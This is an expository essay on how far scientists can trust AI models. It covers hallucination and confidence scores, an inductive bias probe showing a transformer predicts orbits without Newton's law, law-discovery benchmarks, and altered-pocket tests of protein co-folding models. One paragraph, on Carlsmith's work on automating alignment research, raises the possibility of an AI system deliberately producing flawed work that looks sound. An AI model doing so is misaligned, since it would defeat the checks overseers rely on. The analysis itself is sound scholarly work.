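Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, agrees that trusting a model only because of its past performance is precarious. He calls this "brute inductivism", a name he credits to Duede. But he argues that the best scientific systems have more than a track record to support them. His examples are AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and the weather model GenCast.

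Both are generative models, which produce complex outputs such as a whole molecule or a weather map. Such models can hallucinate, producing plausible but false details. Rathkopf calls a hallucination corrosive if it changes what scientists conclude and they can't tell where such errors are likely. The atom counter isn't a generative model, but its mistakes about flat molecules would be similarly dangerous to a chemist who had never thought about crystals. Rathkopf describes two defences.

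The first is theory-guided training. Training adjusts a network to reduce a penalty for its errors. In Rathkopf's account of AlphaFold, the penalty also goes up when a predicted structure breaks the rules of chemistry, for example by placing two atoms closer together than their sizes allow. The evidence for those rules comes largely from experiments other than those that supplied the training structures, so both sets of experiments support the predictions. GenCast gets some of its theory from its training data, which are reconstructions of past weather that use physical models to fill gaps in the observations.

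These rules exclude impossible outputs, but many false outputs still pass. A protein structure can have sound chemistry at every bond and still be folded the wrong way, and Rathkopf himself notes that generative models tend to get local detail right more often than overall structure. The defence is also weaker where theory is incomplete, which is often where scientists most want a model's help.

The second defence is to screen outputs by confidence. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score, using a component trained on experimentally determined structures to estimate how far off the prediction is likely to be. For stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, AlphaFold gives low scores and draws a loose strand. GenCast instead produces many forecasts with different random seeds, and meteorologists know to be careful where the forecasts differ.

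Rathkopf prefers confidence scores to a filter that discards any output unlike the training data. Such a filter removed 95 per cent of hallucinations in an experiment on artificial data, but in real research it would also discard discoveries. A confidence score, by contrast, can be high even for a structure unlike any in the training set.

Meteorologists check GenCast's warnings with the spread–skill ratio, which divides the typical disagreement among the forecasts (the spread) by the typical error of their average. GenCast's ratio stayed close to 1 over a range of forecast lengths, which means that its spread was typically about as large as its error. This is good evidence, but the ratio is an average and can hide individual failures. For example, a model's forecasts could have a spread of 1.3 degrees every day, with an error of 1 degree on nine days out of ten and 2.8 degrees on the tenth.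 The typical error, calculated as a root mean square, is also 1.3 degrees, so the ratio is 1 even though the model is badly overconfident on the tenth day. The spread also doesn't show mistakes that all the forecasts share.

Rathkopf accepts that confidence scores are fallible, but he relies on the fact that AlphaFold's high scores have matched later experiments remarkably well. That is also a track record, though of the scores rather than the predictions. It still improves on brute inductivism, because it helps scientists decide which predictions to doubt. But past agreement between scores and experiments cannot by itself establish whether the scores still work for a very unfamiliar kind of molecule.

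Rathkopf also thinks Duede draws too sharp a line between discovery and justification. Backcountry skiers already use GenCast's forecasts through an app called OpenSnow, and they have to decide whether to go before they know how the weather will turn out. Biologists likewise treat high-confidence AlphaFold structures as probably roughly correct before testing them. In Rathkopf's view, the way these systems are built and screened partly justifies such beliefs before they are checked.

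### Who answers for a result

In Duede's cases, somebody eventually supplies a proof or a theory and can defend it. When scientists accept a network's output directly, it is less clear who can do that. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) approaches this problem by looking at how scientists depend on one another. A research team may include specialists who can't check each other's work, and many philosophers of science think that such a team needs trust, which is more than reliance. A climber relies on a rope, but the rope can't betray the climber's trust, because only a person can be held responsible for careless or dishonest work.

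Scientists also depend on instruments they don't understand. According to Koskinen, philosophers accept this as long as someone understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Opaque AI systems don't fit this account, because nobody fully understands how they reach their results and they can't take responsibility themselves. Koskinen considers treating a scientist and an AI system as one extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole, but argues that this also conflicts with the usual account of trust in science.

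A reliabilist could reply that people can be accountable for the testing, as the head of the company's modelling group can be for which compounds she tested and which uses she warned against. That covers a lot of what her colleagues need. But if a chemist asks her why the model marked one odd-looking compound as soluble, she can only say how often it has been right about similar ones. A human colleague who had made that prediction could explain the reasoning, and perhaps notice a mistake while doing so.

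Koskinen concludes that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of this kind of dependence. The lack of an account doesn't show that the results are unjustified. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

### Understanding in the scientists and in the system

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists may mistake a tool's accurate predictions for their own understanding of the subject. They may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or take a tool to be objective when it reflects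 the standpoint of the people who made it and chose its data.

The drug company could easily fall into the first of these. A chemist who reads the model's printed explanation beside 190 correct predictions may feel that she now knows why compounds dissolve, even if the explanation is the false one about oxygen and nitrogen. Messeri and Crockett present no experiment, only an argument, so they don't establish how common such illusions are. The illusions should still concern reliabilists, because two of Durán and Formanek's four grounds depend heavily on people who know the subject. If a generation of chemists consulted the model and stopped thinking about crystals, they would be worse at judging when the model was reliable.

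A separate question is whether the system itself needs to understand anything. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that it can make a discovery without humanlike cognition. For them, a discovery reveals or bridges a gap in existing knowledge. Their example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who was a second-year doctoral student in 1967 when she noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. She couldn't explain it, but she and her colleagues later established that it came from a new kind of star, a pulsar. People rightly credit her with the discovery, so Duede and Friedman conclude that deep expertise and knowledge of the whole field can't be essential. One could object that she knew enough to see that the signal was unusual and to keep collecting data.

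Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a packing problem. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a box before the next one is known, using as few boxes as possible overall. A standard rule puts each item in the box where it will leave the least space. Researchers had a language model write new rules as short programs. Another program tested each rule on a set of items and counted the boxes, and the researchers' system gave high-scoring rules back to the language model to improve. After about a million rounds, the system had a new rule that packs items tightly but tends to avoid leaving gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering the rule because the researchers could not have found it alone.

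That seems a reasonable use of the word "discovery", but it doesn't help anyone decide when to believe an AI system. In the packing case, a separate program had counted the boxes, so people could believe that the rule worked. A system may deserve credit for an idea even when all the justification for it comes from somewhere else.

Duede and Friedman concede that current AI systems may lack the social standing that some people require of a discoverer, and that the capacities they consider inessential are still useful to science. For example, a scientist who can explain why a finding matters helps others decide whether to spend time and money on it. If AI systems make discoveries but can't explain why they matter, research institutions will have to find another way to guide these decisions.

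### Evaluating the output or the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating AI systems' work on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People can evaluate the output, by examining the proposed method or argument itself, or the process, by asking whether the system that produced it can be trusted to do such work well. Output is easier to evaluate when an experiment or a formal method can provide a clear test, and harder when the work is conceptual, such as an argument about how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave.

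Bayes' rule shows why the process matters more when outputs are hard to check. In the invented figures below, a process produces sound results either 50 or 90 per cent of the time. A strong check and a weak check each pass 95 per cent of sound results, but the strong check passes 5 per cent of unsound results and the weak check passes 80 per cent. The last two columns give the chance that a result that passes is sound.

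| Sound results from the process | After a strong check | After a weak check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 54% |
| 90% | 99% | 91% |

People can mostly believe results that pass a strong check, even those from the poor process. Passing a weak check adds little confidence, so nearly all of it has to come from knowledge of the process. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that an AI system might deliberately produce flawed work that looks good. Unsound results would then be more likely to pass, so passing would be even weaker evidence that a result is sound.

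Durán and Formanek's four grounds are all ways of evaluating a process without looking inside it, and a reliabilist could use them for alignment research too. But a system's track record comes from problems where people can tell whether it was right. Problems where they can't tell may differ in other ways as well, so success on the first kind is uncertain evidence of success on the second.

The two sides disagree least about predictions within tested conditions. Even Oh and Jin accept a good track record as a basis for prediction. Duede agrees that success on a random held-out test supports confidence in further cases from the same source, and Durán claims reliability only over an appropriate range of cases. On any of these views, the chemists can use their model for familiar compounds without knowing how it works, but they have to know which compounds count as familiar. They need their understanding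 of crystals for this, because the 190 correct predictions don't show that a molecule's flatness matters more than, say, the year in which someone first made it.

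## Experiments in which the true law is known

The drug company's chemists can't compare their model with the true law of solubility, because nobody fully knows that law. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a simulated world. They choose the law, generate data from it, train a model on the data, and test whether the model relies on the law or on something else that gives the same answers. In Oh and Jin's notation, they know *f* as well as *h*. Nanda's experiment with a modular addition network was of this kind. Planetary motion is a harder test, because there are two well-known ways to predict an orbit correctly.

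### Kepler's orbits and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is nearer the sun. Anyone who has fitted the ellipse can predict the planet's position years ahead. But Kepler's rules contain no forces, so they don't describe how hard the sun pulls on Mercury or how two heavy planets change each other's orbits.

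Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the pull between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses and explains tides and the flight of cannonballs. It also predicts that the ellipses become inaccurate when planets are heavy enough, or close enough together, to disturb one another.

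A model that predicts orbits well might be using Newton's law of gravity or only Kepler's ellipses. Testing it on more orbits of the same kind won't show which, but asking it for the force might. Mercury's distance from the sun varies between about 0.31 and 0.47 times the Earth's average distance, so by Newton's law the sun pulls on it about 2.3 times as hard at the nearest point as at the farthest. Kepler's ellipse gives the two distances but not the ratio of the forces.

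### Accurate orbits without the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and left out the pull between planets because it was small. They recorded the positions of the planets and the sun every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and learned to predict each position from the earlier ones.

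It became very good at this. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to give the force on each planet of our solar system as an arrow with a direction and a length. They supplied the true arrow for 1 per cent of the points. A physicist who recognised the arrows as forces could have filled in the rest, but the network's arrows were poor.

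To find out what rule the network might be following, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its answers. They did this for five random samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

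Such a result could mean that the search was too weak to find Newton's law, so the researchers ran a control. They gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict each force from the two most similar labelled examples. When they ran the same search on those predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

The control had an advantage, though, because it received the masses directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so no network could infer it from the path. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues scaled the arrows so that the longest in each system had length 1. In the test of strength, they also included two labelled forces from every test system, so that the network only had to infer how the force changes with distance. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each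 visibly moves the other. For this network, the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which gets weaker with distance but omits one of the masses.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network lacks Newton's law. The same fine-tuned network answered all five samples, which were drawn at random from the same test set, so if it used five separate laws, each sample would contain a mix of them. A simpler reading is that the network's errors follow no short formula, and because the search always returns one, it fits each sample with the closest combination of sines and cosines it finds.

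### The inductive bias probe

A network might be organised around Newton's law but still predict force badly, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A few examples always fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of those rules over others. Someone who thinks in terms of masses and distances will generalise from ten examples differently from someone who thinks in terms of ellipses.

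The probe works as follows.

1. The researchers postulate a state, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next according to the law. For a token moving along a line of squares, the state is its current square.
2. They invent many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state. For example, they toss a coin for each square, and every sequence of moves that ends on that square gets the result, 0 or 1.
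3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and record its answers for other inputs.
4. They count how often two inputs get the same answer, across all the copies.

The labels are random, so there is nothing for the model to get right about the world. What matters is which inputs it treats alike. If φ(x) is the state of input x and m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer, the two scores are:

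R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB (respecting state) measures whether the model gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D-IB (distinguishing state) measures whether it gives different answers to inputs in different states.

A small invented example shows how these experiments work. A token starts on square 1. Sequences A (right) and B (right, pause) move it to square 2, and sequences C (right, right) and D (right, right, pause) move it to square 3. Each dataset contains two other sequences, labeled by coin toss. One reaches square 2 with a final move to the right, and the other reaches square 3 and then pauses. One model tracks the square, and another uses only the last move. Both fit the two training examples perfectly, whatever the labels are.

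| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | Model that tracks the square (A, B, C, D) | Model that uses the last move (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Two pairs share a square, A with B and C with D, which makes eight comparisons over the four datasets. The model that tracks the square gives matching answers in all eight, so its R-IB is 1. The last-move model gives matching answers in only four, so its R-IB is 0.5. The other four pairs have different squares, which makes 16 comparisons. The tracking model's answers differ in eight of these and the last-move model's in four, so their D-IB scores are 0.5 and 0.25.

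A perfect model gets only 0.5 on D-IB here because two coin flips match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that answered 0 to everything would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

The planets' states are continuous, so they used a version that measures how close two answers are. They made 100 datasets whose labels were simple functions of the Newtonian quantities, and compared the network with a model given those quantities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

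### Squares on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on two games. In the first, a token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five squares. The second is Othello, where the state is the whole board. They trained several types of network to predict the next move and compared each with an untrained copy. The table gives the scores for the transformer and the LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step and updates a running summary.

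| Network | Line of five, R-IB | Line of five, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the trained networks chose legal moves at least 99 per cent of the time in both games, but the trained transformer's R-IB on a line of five squares was only 0.48. The networks scored well on very short lines and worse as the lines grew. In Othello, training on about 20 million games did not change the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB.

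Many different Othello boards allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish such boards. The probe supports this explanation. Among pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the legal moves on the incorrect board still matched those on the real one, so the network had learned the part of the state that its training rewarded.

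This result is compatible with the earlier experiment in which researchers altered an Othello network's internal record of the board and its moves changed accordingly. A network can use such a record to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something new from 100 examples.

Another of Vafa and colleagues' findings is less secure. They report that networks with better probe scores did better when fine-tuned on three further questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. They give the correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives negative values for all three, so a better combined score went with lower accuracy, partly because one untrained network had an extreme score. Yet every trained network beat its untrained copy on every question. For example, the trained transformer was right about the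 majority colour 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. Training had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

### Changing the design of the network

The planetary result could reflect a limit of transformers or the way this particular one was built. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *From Kepler to Newton* and change three things.

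Liu and colleagues begin with how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word with its own list of numbers. These lists start out random, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that the best linear readout of the true coordinate from these lists had an R² of only about 0.86. Without a good map of positions, the network can't measure the distances that Newton's law depends on. They accept that the map might be stored in a form that a linear readout misses. The accuracy of the orbits suggests that later parts of the network recovered much of it.

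Using fewer bins improved the map. The network can also use plain coordinates instead of bins, with training that minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added a little random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect input. With the best noise level, plain coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of data they tried.

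This still didn't produce Newton's law, but changing the context length (the number of past positions the network can use) did. Liu and colleagues searched networks with different context lengths for linear readouts of the force and of the ellipse's dimensions.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

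With 100 positions, the network's internal activity describes an ellipse, as Kepler did. With two, it describes a force. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation because they show how fast the planet is moving, and the law supplies the rest:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions are usually too few to fit an ellipse accurately, so the shortcut is no longer available.

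The reply shows that the original failure depended on design choices, but not that a standard transformer finds Newton's law unaided. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two positions. Given those positions, only the acceleration is missing from the formula above, so a network that predicts accurately almost has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. Their world was also simpler, with one planet and a fixed sun that had the same mass every time, so the network never had to learn what mass does. And they measured what a readout can recover, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what the network did with a new task.

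The network with the long context also predicted better far into the future, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors. A scientist who didn't know the law and picked the most accurate predictor would therefore have chosen Kepler's description over Newton's.

### Limits of the probe

Fine-tuning changes the network it is meant to examine. A low score might mean that the original network had no Newtonian structure, or that training on a handful of examples bypassed structure that was there. The comparison with untrained copies helps a little, but the scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the researchers use, so a single score reflects both the network and the training procedure. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85.

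The probe also needs a postulated law, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A poor score shows that the network isn't organised around the state they proposed, but it doesn't show what the network uses instead. They had to think of the legal-moves explanation themselves and then test it.

A good score can also be ambiguous. If the sun's mass is known, an ellipse plus the planet's place and direction of travel on it contains the same information as the planet's position and velocity. R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, so they would be the same for Kepler's description and Newton's. The continuous version of the probe can distinguish the two descriptions, but only because the researchers also specify which functions of the state should be easy to learn.

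The drug company could still use the approach. Its chemists could invent an artificial chemistry in which a known formula for water and crystal determines what dissolves, generate data with the same gaps as their own, and train the same type of model on it. If the model still relied on counting atoms, they would have a good reason to distrust their real model. If it found the formula, they would know only that this type of model can find that kind of law from that kind of data.

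Finally, these were small networks trained on one kind of data, whereas large language models are also trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues tested three such models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 points on a planet's path and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the numbers for the other points. Most of the predictions were poor. However, this test was much smaller than the main one, with only five solar systems and no fine-tuning.

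### Altered laws

A further problem with language models is that they can recite Newton's law. If an experimenter simulates ordinary gravity and the model returns the right formula, the experimenter can't tell whether it inferred the formula from the data or recalled it from training. Experimenters usually address this by changing the law in the simulation.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale, with 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. In one alteration, the force of gravity falls with the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4, so a single well-chosen pair of measurements exposes the change. The model chooses its own experiments in a simulator. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that success depends mainly on whether the model's final formula is equivalent to the hidden one, so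 a close fit to the measurements is not enough.

Zheng and colleagues found that leading models could find the law, but their success rate dropped steeply when the law was part of a more complicated system or the measurements were noisy. Letting the models run code sometimes made the stronger ones perform worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for an adequate formula.

Later results follow the same pattern. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models on NewtonBench. The best of them, Muse Glimmer, found 94 per cent of the easy laws when the simulator showed the law directly, but 12.5 per cent of the hard ones inside complex systems. A program that recorded each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it raised Muse Glimmer's overall score from 66.5 to 72.1 per cent.

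The most informative test of recent flagship models is SciLaws-Bench, which Huang, Liu and colleagues presented in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026). They collected 118 problems from current research and, for each, added new terms or other structure to a published formula. They hid the modified formula in a simulator tuned to the original data. Fourteen models could then query the simulator and propose a law. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 per cent of problems, while GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, recovered it in none.

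Huang and colleagues also tested the models' memory by asking for each published formula without providing any data. All fourteen models could reproduce 11 of the formulas, and none could reproduce another 46. On average, the models recovered at least the published part of the hidden law 92 per cent of the time on the familiar problems, compared with 61 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. But they recovered the complete law in 12 to 13 per cent of cases whether or not the problem was familiar, so memory evidently helped only with the published part. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, every model found the textbook form but none found the altered one.

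GPT-6's success rate fell only slightly, to 39 per cent, on the formulas that no model could recite, so its results can't be mainly recall. The models ran at medium reasoning effort with at most 30 rounds of interaction, and might do better with more effort or more rounds.

Part of the same benchmark uses real data for which nobody knows the true law. Huang and colleagues scored each formula in this part on how well it fitted held-out data and, separately, on whether it met scientific requirements taken from the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid only 54 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a similar split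 among agents experimenting on simulated particles, where GPT-5.5 predicted the motion best but Claude Opus 4.7 explained it better.

Altering a law has its own weakness, because a model may treat the test as a trick and report a change where there is none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) controls for this by including a simulated room with ordinary physics alongside 14 rooms that each have one altered law.

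A model that recovers an altered law gives the experimenter an explicit formula, which the planetary network never produced. She can test the formula without the model and apply it to distances the model never tried. She still doesn't know whether the model reasoned its way to the exponent of 1.5 or wrote a program that tried fifty exponents and kept the best. The difference may not matter much for a formula she can check this thoroughly. It matters more for the solubility model, which gives the chemists predictions but no formula to test.

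## Changing the inputs of scientific models

The chemists can't examine a formula in the solubility model, but they can choose its inputs. They can change one thing about a molecule, run the model again, and compare the change in its output with the change the principle predicts. They can do this without the complete law of solubility or access to the model's internals, as long as they know what effect that change to the molecule should have.

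### How an input intervention works

The chemists first change something that matters under the principle. They add a methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to one of the flat molecules, in a position where it twists the molecule out of shape. Twisted molecules stack less neatly, so the crystal is weaker and the compound often dissolves better, even though a methyl group attracts water poorly. The atom counter predicts the opposite, because the extra carbon lowers its ratio.

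Researchers can test a model by changing its input in a way that shouldn't affect the prediction. Chemistry software, for example, often stores a molecule as a line of text that lists its atoms, and the same molecule can be written in many valid ways, depending on which atom comes first. Rewriting the line doesn't change the molecule, so the prediction should stay the same.

| How the model works | Methyl group twists the molecule | Same molecule, written from another atom |
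|---|---|---|
| Weighs water against crystal | More soluble | No change |
| Counts atoms | Same or less soluble | No change |
| Matches the text against stored examples | Hard to predict | Often changes |

The chemists need both tests. A model that gave every compound the same answer would pass the second, and one whose answers changed erratically with any change to the input would sometimes pass the first by luck. The chemists should also check how much the answer changes, since it can move in the right direction by far too much or too little.

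The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by varying whether the questioner knew the answer, which has no bearing on arithmetic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know it.

Features that were correlated in the training data stay correlated in a random held-out test set, but an intervention breaks the correlation, as swapping the markers on the chest X-rays did.

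Held-out tests also suffer from leakage, which happens when information about the test cases gets into training. Suppose the drug company measured some compounds twice under different names. A random split would put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model could get the second right by remembering the first. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews of published work that looked for such faults. Reviewers found leakage or related problems in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and all 17 in satellite imaging. Those three reviews date from 2019 and 2020, so the counts don't measure current practice.

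Leakage raises a held-out score because the memorized answer is correct. If someone changes the input so that the correct answer is different, the memorized answer becomes wrong, and a model that relies on it does badly.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

Many drugs work as ligands, molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. A co-folding model, such as AlphaFold 3, takes the protein's sequence of amino acids and the ligand's chemical structure and predicts the shape of the two together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their measured position. When researchers also specified the pocket, AlphaFold 3 got over 93 per cent right, compared with about 60 per cent for AutoDock Vina, a widely used physics-based program.

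*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether this accuracy depends on the forces between atoms. The main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail, which positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket help to hold. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, in three different ways. The first used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to empty the pocket. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily, to fill it. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

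AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, put ATP in the right place in the unaltered protein, and all four still put it there when the pocket was empty. With the packed pocket, some predictions shifted, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms. With the inverted pocket, the models again kept ATP in its original site.

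To find out where the ligand should have gone, Masters and colleagues simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how likely the ligand was to stay bound. They did the same for glucose in another protein, adding methyl groups one at a time so that the glucose fitted the pocket less well and formed fewer bonds with it.

| Protein and ligand | Alteration | Chance of being bound in the simulation |
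|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP | None | 0.61 |
| CDK2 and ATP | Pocket emptied | 0.42 |
| CDK2 and ATP | Pocket packed | 0.00 |
| CDK2 and ATP | Pocket inverted | 0.00 |
| Glucose dehydrogenase and glucose | None | 0.91 |
| Glucose dehydrogenase and glucose | One methyl group | 0.81 |
| Glucose dehydrogenase and glucose | Two methyl groups | 0.06 |
| Glucose dehydrogenase and glucose | Three or more | 0.00 |

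The emptied pocket is a poor test. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and has plenty of room, so a model that leaves it there isn't clearly wrong. The packed and inverted pockets provide much better evidence.

The glucose results show why the size of a response matters. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group was added, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar still has a 0.81 chance of staying bound at that point, so Chai-1's response was too large. Boltz-1 left the sugar near its original site even with every methyl group added. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually.

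The models showed some sensitivity to physics. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with increasingly positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually placed part of the molecule outside the pocket. The other two models barely changed their predictions.

The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the pocket alterations on MEK1, a protein bound to an inhibitor in a structure that none of the models had trained on. They found this complex through Runs N' Poses, a dataset that scores such complexes by their similarity to training data. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got even the unaltered complex wrong. The other three models got it right and kept the inhibitor in nearly the same place after every alteration.

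They also altered the pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in place. Among complexes with confidence scores above 80 out of 100, it placed 78 per cent of the ligands correctly before the alterations, and 42 to 52 per cent were still in that position afterwards. This is a problem for Rathkopf's argument that confidence scores tell scientists which predictions to doubt. The scores did little to separate the ligands that moved from those that stayed, though they may work well for natural proteins.

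Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Before making a prediction, most of these models search databases of sequences and known structures for related proteins. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so a search for a version with 11 changes probably returns much the same relatives. The model may then be using the heuristic that proteins in this family hold this ligand in this pocket. The heuristic works for most natural proteins, because related proteins tend to keep the same pocket. It would be unreliable for mutations that stop a drug from binding, which make some tumours resistant to treatment.

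Another kind of test leaves the molecules unchanged and sorts them by how closely they resemble the training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy correlates strongly with this similarity on every measure of success used. Models sometimes failed to generate the correct position, and sometimes generated it but ranked another higher. The complexes are real, so this test avoids the objection that its inputs are unnatural. But unfamiliar complexes may also be harder for other reasons, and the test can't separate those reasons from unfamiliarity itself. The altered-pocket and similarity tests have different weaknesses, and the results of both are consistent with the family heuristic.

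A co-folding model can be useful without getting the physics right. Masters and colleagues themselves call the predictions useful starting points for hypotheses. Some evidence for this comes from AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures without ligands. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that researchers searching for new ligands did about as well with its predicted structures as with experimental ones. In those searches, however, a separate physics-inspired program scored how well each ligand fitted.

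The 2025 experiments cover four models, and developers have since released others, including Boltz-2. Researchers would have to repeat the alterations on a newer model to find out whether it has overcome the problem. A better benchmark score wouldn't show this, since AlphaFold 3 had the problem despite an excellent score.

### Shortcuts that aren't inputs

Materials scientists often can't run the same kind of test, because an ordinary model's inputs don't include an author's name to swap. If the model uses authorship at all, it infers it from the composition, and changing the composition changes the chemistry too. In the study described earlier, Jablonka predicted the properties of materials from guesses about who had published them, where and when. That tests whether a rival explanation could account for an ordinary model's score, but it doesn't change that model's inputs.

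One of Jablonka's tasks was to identify the most heat-resistant tenth of metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal atoms and carbon-based linkers. The bibliographic model was 90.1 per cent accurate and the chemical model 92.3 per cent. Jablonka's baseline, which answers "yes" at random for a tenth of the materials, would be about 82 per cent accurate (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But as with the solar cells, always answering "no" would score about as well as the bibliographic model.

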